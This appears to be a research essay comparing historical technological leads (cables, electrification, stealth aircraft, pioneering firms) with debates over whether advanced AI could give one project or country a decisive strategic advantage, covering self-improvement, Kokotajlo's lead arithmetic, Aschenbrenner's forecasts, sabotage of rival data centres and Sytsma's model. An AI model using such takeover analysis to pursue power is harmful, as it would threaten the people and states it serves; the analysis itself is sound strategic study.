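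The British government used this private network for state purposes. Companies had to give official messages priority when asked and could not employ foreigners at their stations, according to Chest of Books' *The Neutral Use Of Cables*, an article from a supplement to *Scientific American*. In 1902 a cable across the Pacific completed the "All Red Line", a route around the world that came ashore only on British territory. A British defence committee calculated in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate the United Kingdom.

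Germany was far easier to isolate. On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut the German cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send overseas messages by radio, which the British could intercept, or over neutral countries' cables, some of which ran through Britain. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram over an American diplomatic line proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers read it as it passed through London, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war that April.

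Britain's advantage in cables is one of the clearest cases of a technological lead that lasted for decades and mattered in a major war, but it was far from decisive. Germany fought on for more than four years without its cables, and Britain needed powerful allies to win.

Britain's advantage then faded for two reasons. Other countries, especially the United States, laid more cables. By 1921 British companies owned about 130,000 of the world's 298,000 nautical miles of cable, or 44%, according to *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, an old encyclopaedia entry. Radio reduced the advantage more. From 1926 the Marconi company opened shortwave services between Britain and its dominions that were much cheaper than cables, and took so much of their traffic that Britain merged its cable and radio companies in 1929. Marconi's company was British, so Britain did not fall behind in the new technology. But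 a shortwave station needed no chain of islands or special ships, so any industrial country could build one and send messages without relying on British cables.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that historians and strategists pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he proposes that one great power overtakes another economically by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and works best alongside other inventions. The more common explanation is that the rising power dominates a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and collects monopoly profits from it.

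A technology like electricity takes decades to spread, because users have to change much else first. The economic historian Paul David described how American factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when factories had a separate motor on each machine and could rearrange the work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the scarce resource while such a technology spreads is ordinary engineers who can adapt it to one industry after another. He calls the schools and institutions that train them "skill infrastructure", and tests the idea on three industrial revolutions.

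- **The first, in Britain.** Ding attributes Britain's rise to the spread of machinery across many trades. Britain had a large class of mechanics and civil engineers, many of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.
- **The second, in the late nineteenth century.** Germany had outstanding scientists and dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the productivity leader. American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and spread basic chemical processes more widely than German ones did.
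- **The third, in the late twentieth century.** Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and other new industries, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not. Computers spread more widely through the American economy, including its service industries, and American productivity rose quickly in the 1990s.

The British case does not help much in choosing between the two theories, because Britain was both a leading inventor and the country that used machines most widely. The other two cases are more informative, since Germany and Japan had the leading sectors but did not take the overall lead. In Ding's account, the originator of a technology can easily gain less from it than a country that is better at using it. That country's advantage can then last for generations, because a rival cannot steal a school system or a workforce.

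The main criticism of Ding's theory is that it works only in hindsight. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that Ding gives no way to tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that he does not specify beforehand which institutions spread these technologies well, and so risks calling institutions effective just because the technologies spread. Ding accepts that the institutions have taken different forms, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but argues that they have served the same function in each revolution.

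David Kang explains the Japanese case more simply, arguing that Japan was too small. With roughly half the American population, it would have needed about twice the American output per person to match total American output. Ding replies that he measures power by combining the size of an economy with its efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. Ding is right that Japan was a serious competitor, but its smaller population still explains much of why it stopped short, so the case supports him less than it first appears to.

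Even if Ding is right, the advantage he describes differs from the one in the argument about superintelligence. It builds up over decades, while rivals can see it happening, and it has made countries the richest without enabling them to rule the others.

### Weapons that have become harder to copy

The *Dreadnought* race suggests that a determined industrial state can copy a new weapon within a few years. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was true in 1906 but no longer holds for the most advanced weapons. Their main evidence is the F-22, a stealth fighter that the United States put into service in 2005. China began work on a rival, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. They say the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 in 2018, even though Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft.

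They attribute the change to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 on 1.7 million. As parts multiply, they can interfere with one another in more ways, and small errors can ruin the result. Three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

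An imitator therefore needs laboratories, machine tools and specialists that civilian industry no longer supplies. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, for example, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. An imitator also needs know-how that nobody has written down, much of which exists only in the shared experience of large teams. Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, but no single engineer could do the same for the F-35, an American fighter that more than 6,000 engineers worked on.

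The United States has had trouble reproducing some of its own military technology. When it needed more of a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it found few records and almost none of the staff who had made it in the 1980s. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the Air Force found that restarting it would cost about $10 billion.

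These examples are strong evidence that stolen blueprints are not enough. The comparison between Germany and China is weaker evidence that complexity caused the whole delay. Gilli and Gilli treat both countries as starting with little relevant experience, but Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, with excellent steel, chemicals and electrical engineering. China in the 1990s was a poor country whose experience of building combat aircraft came mostly from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, so it would have taken longer than Germany to copy almost anything.

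China has also made progress since their study. It now has hundreds of J-20s, and in December 2024 observers photographed two new Chinese stealth designs in flight. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) concluded that China did not lead those industries overall but was ahead in some, and would probably match or pass Western firms in many others within about a decade. This is compatible with Mauro Gilli's statement in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019) that imitation had become much harder but not impossible.

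A rival may not need to copy a weapon to counter it. Gady pointed out that an American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion, while a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million. Mauro Gilli accepted the point but noted that China was also building carriers, submarines and fighters, which suggests that it did not regard missiles as a full substitute. The United States was the only country with a stealth fighter of this class for twelve years, three times as long as its monopoly on atomic bombs. China's military position in the western Pacific grew stronger during those twelve years.

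### What happens to pioneering firms

Business researchers have measured first-mover advantage more systematically than historians of war have. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used reports from the time to trace the first sellers in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of the pioneers failed and that the average pioneer's market share was 10%. The firms that led during the early growth of each market had entered 13 years later on average, but only 8% of them failed and their average share was 28%. Earlier studies had found a larger advantage for pioneers partly because they surveyed only firms that had survived. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort (2001) studied 46 new products and found that the average time before competitors entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in 1967–1986. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators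 kept only about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

States differ from firms in ways that could make their leads last longer. A firm's engineers can usually resign, its rivals can usually buy its product and take it apart, and it cannot lawfully sabotage a competitor's factory. A state can keep its work secret, forbid exports and use force. Nordhaus's figure also means something different for a state, because gains that pass from an inventor to customers in the same country still make that country richer. But a great power that falls behind usually survives and can spend decades catching up, while a firm may go bankrupt.

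## Whether advanced AI would depart from the historical pattern

Most people who expect advanced AI to give someone a decisive advantage accept that steamships, cables and atomic bombs gave no one such an advantage. They think these cases are a poor guide to AI, and the reason they give most often is that AI could do the research that produces better AI.

### Self-improvement

Every growth trend in recorded history comes from people whose brains stayed about the same. Farmers, scientists and engineers could use their gains to improve their tools and schools, but not to speed up their own neurons. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that these trends will therefore be misleading once AI systems do the research, since an AI could use its gains to improve its own speed and design.

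Yudkowsky's example is computing speed, which for decades doubled about every 18 months. If the researchers who design chips are programs running on chips, they think twice as fast after the first 18-month doubling. The next doubling then takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In the continuous version, *y* is the researchers' accumulated thinking time and chip speed is *e^y*, so *dy/dt = e^y*. The solution, *y = −ln(c − t)*, goes to infinity at time *c*. Yudkowsky does not take this curve literally, because physical limits would stop it, but he thinks it shows that research should go much faster when researchers can speed themselves up.

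Robin Hanson prefers to start from history, an approach Yudkowsky has called "reference class tennis" because everyone can pick a different set of past events to compare AI with. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson answers that he uses the past only as a weak guide. He compares FOOM with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the last three events that suddenly and lastingly raised the world's growth rate. Such events are very rare. Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Dozens of other new factors appeared over the same few million years without having such an effect, so Hanson doubts that one more will.

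Yudkowsky has the better argument about growth rates, since a trend produced by human researchers is weak evidence of what much faster researchers would do. But faster growth does not by itself put one project ahead. He recognises this, and argues that the country with the most knowledge does not pull ever further ahead of the others because knowledge crosses borders. China, for example, could grow faster than Australia by importing what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not pass to chimpanzees. The dispute is therefore largely about whether improvements in AI would spread to other projects or stay with the project that made them.

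Hanson made his main argument that AI advances would spread in 2014, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that to take over the world, a project would have to improve its software faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else is already trying hard. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" by himself. Firms that find improvements usually sell access to them, which pays for more research and lets others build on the result. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up that income.

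Two of Hanson's premises have not held up well. He thought that a broadly capable system would need thousands of good modules, each improved separately, and that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Developers instead train one large model on a lot of data, and it acquires many skills together. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models on chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering. One project can therefore improve hundreds of skills at once, which Hanson thought would be very hard.

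His doubt that a single project could out-innovate the world has held up better, as has his observation that progress in software mostly depends on hardware getting cheaper. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to make a model and its performance on standard tests. A small laboratory with a clever idea gains much less from it if using it requires a huge data centre.

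Yudkowsky listed the conditions under which he would expect one project to get far ahead of the others, and the conditions under which he would expect progress to stay spread across many projects. Conditions in late 2026 don't fully match either list.

| | One project pulls away | Progress stays spread out | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to exchange them | Broadly similar |
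| Leading projects | Few | Many | Few |
| Discoveries | Kept secret | Sold or published | Developers sell use of their models but keep many methods secret |
| Followers | Fall further behind | Catch up | Catch up quickly |

Yudkowsky leaned towards the first outcome, mainly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement. He noted that if one discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to make the same discovery in those five seconds. He also admitted that open-source chess programs, which improved faster because their authors shared ideas, had made him take the second outcome more seriously.

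In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In most of these arguments, AI remains limited until one project builds a system that can do nearly everything. Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI would take over the many tasks in AI research at different times, so the feedback from AI improving AI would build up gradually. That feedback could still become very fast, but rivals would see it coming and could start automating their own research.

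### The size of the leading project

Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity. Multiplying the budget by that gain gives the equivalent of $10 trillion in ordinary spending, which he considered a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

A commenter in Grace's reading group objected that a project could target those armed forces, or steal, without outproducing the whole economy. Christiano replied that theft would work only if the project were better at it than everyone else. He thought AI was better suited to producing things than to fighting, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. He conceded that an abrupt change in what is valuable could matter. For example, if AI research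 suddenly became far more important than anything else, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%.

The estimate also depends on the budget. A project spending $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same output, and a state could spend more than that. Christiano later agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up. Kokotajlo, who quotes this concession, thinks a company could also gain a decisive advantage by capturing a government from within, through lobbying and activism strengthened by AI. Pizarro's rule through a captive emperor is a partial precedent, although Pizarro also had soldiers.

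### Speed and secrecy

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a soft takeoff, meaning a transition that is fast but continuous and spread over many projects. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that a 30-year lead in the industrial era would have been enough to conquer the world. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much, and technology companies often have leads that long.

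No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its new machinery from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo points out that a whole economy is hard to keep secret for decades. An AI company would have to protect its discoveries for only a few years or months, and spies would not have become 10 or 100 times better at stealing them. He estimated at least a 30% chance that, given a soft takeoff, some project could take over the world.

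He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, whose title abbreviates "decisive strategic advantage". He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. The two are related by a simple division:

*lead in years = ideas only the leader has ÷ ideas its rivals gain per year*

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals gain 10 ideas a year, they need three years to reach the leader's present position. If AI raises their rate to 100 a year, they gain the same 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 300 ideas that its rivals lack.

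The leader speeds up too, but this helps less than one might expect. Kokotajlo imagines two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows while the gap in time stays at three seconds. But if 90% of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, just as publicly available research helps both the leader and the follower, the distance grows only a little and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

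One reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and his own figures suggest the same. A 30-year lead at 10 ideas a year and a 3-year lead at 100 ideas a year both amount to 300 ideas. If dominance takes a lead of 300 ideas, a leader with 30 falls short however fast the world is moving. A general speed-up does not make its existing lead decisive, because it still has to add private ideas faster than its rivals do.

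The length of a lead still matters because the leader has to turn ideas into weapons or factories before rivals catch up. The United States knew how to make atomic bombs in 1945 but had very few of them two years later. A leader less than four months ahead would have to build and use its new weapons in that time, so AI would need to speed up construction as well as research.

Kokotajlo still thought that one company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He also agreed with a commenter that secrets might leak at about the same rate as before while research sped up, which would let the leader hoard more of them. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the shrinking of its lead in time.

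### A national lead and how rivals might respond

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the country with the first superintelligence would dominate all others militarily, because billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would let that country destroy even a rival's nuclear forces, by finding its submarines with better sensors, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones, and shooting down any remaining missiles. If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

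His main precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

The 1991 Gulf War shows how one-sided a battle can become when one army's sensors and weapons are a generation better. It is weaker evidence that such an advantage brings domination, because Iraq was an isolated, middle-sized country without nuclear weapons, and the coalition left its government in power. Aschenbrenner also compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb, but the American nuclear monopoly never brought the "complete dominance" he describes. His forecast therefore depends mostly on what superintelligence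 could invent and how quickly robot factories could build it.

He doubts that the United States will keep its lead by default. He expects China to steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, unless American companies greatly improve their security. He also recalls that Google looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that sole possession of superintelligence could give its owner an overwhelming advantage, which might last indefinitely. But they argue that rivals would try to prevent this. A state that saw another approaching such a monopoly could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, cut the power to its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build, and saboteurs could still reach them through insiders and networks. They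 call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The historical record only partly supports this. The United States considered preventive attacks on the Soviet Union and later on China's nuclear programme, but carried out neither. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate as a great power could. A standoff based on sabotage could also be fragile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence but warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result, using a mathematical model in which the loser of the race cannot retaliate. But the model assumes that the winner dominates completely, so it cannot be evidence that a real winner would dominate.

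*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the technical possibility of a decisive advantage "deeply uncertain", but notes that fear of such an advantage could tempt adversaries into a preventive conflict even if none is possible.

### An economic model of a lasting lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when a temporary lead in AI would keep growing by economic means alone. He models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The gap in quality, Δ*x*, changes according to

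*d(Δx)/dt = φ + λΔx + βΔz*

Here *φ* is a head start that fades, Δ*z* is the gap in use, and *β* measures how much a bloc learns from using its AI. The most important term is *λ*, which is negative when copying and other forms of diffusion tend to close the gap, and positive when better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens on its own.

A lead can grow even when *λ* is negative. Using AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use, an effect whose strength Sytsma calls *ρ*. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when *β* times *ρ* exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise close. If both rates are 0.2 a year, their product is 0.04, so the lead grows when *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 (a product of 0.81) and fades when both are 0.1 (a product of 0.01). This mechanism resembles Ding's account of how countries gain from spreading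 a technology through their economies, except that the leader's gains also improve the technology.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, and the blocs converged in roughly a fifth of them. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. To open such a gap over two decades, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. *λ* was positive in 96% of these extreme cases.

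These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. He drew *λ* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. He derived the upper limit by assuming, for simplicity, that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra progress in software after spying and imitation. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how much the leader would keep, and the simulations cannot settle that disagreement. Sytsma also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and stays under control, and he leaves out alliances. He does not claim that a much richer bloc could force others to obey it.

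The simulations are more useful for comparing responses. Sytsma let the follower try to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the leader was five times richer. When AI progress reinforced itself, even the strongest version of these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 12% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. When it did not, the same measures prevented the gap in 93% of such cases.

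### Leads between AI developers in late 2026

The leads visible in public are short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it took first place on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Eight days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The previous generation was also close, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scoring 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

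Who leads also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first overall but puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead in robotics. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

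Public tests also cover only the models that companies release. The leading developers have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between release dates may not match the gap between their best systems. A company that kept its best model for its own research could gain a lead that outsiders would not see.

A lead in computing power could last longer than a lead in test scores, because a rival that steals an algorithm still needs the chips and electricity to run it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that a leading chip from China's Huawei delivered a third to a half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent chip from America's Nvidia. He did not expect this disadvantage to decide the race, because China had added about as much electrical generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total.
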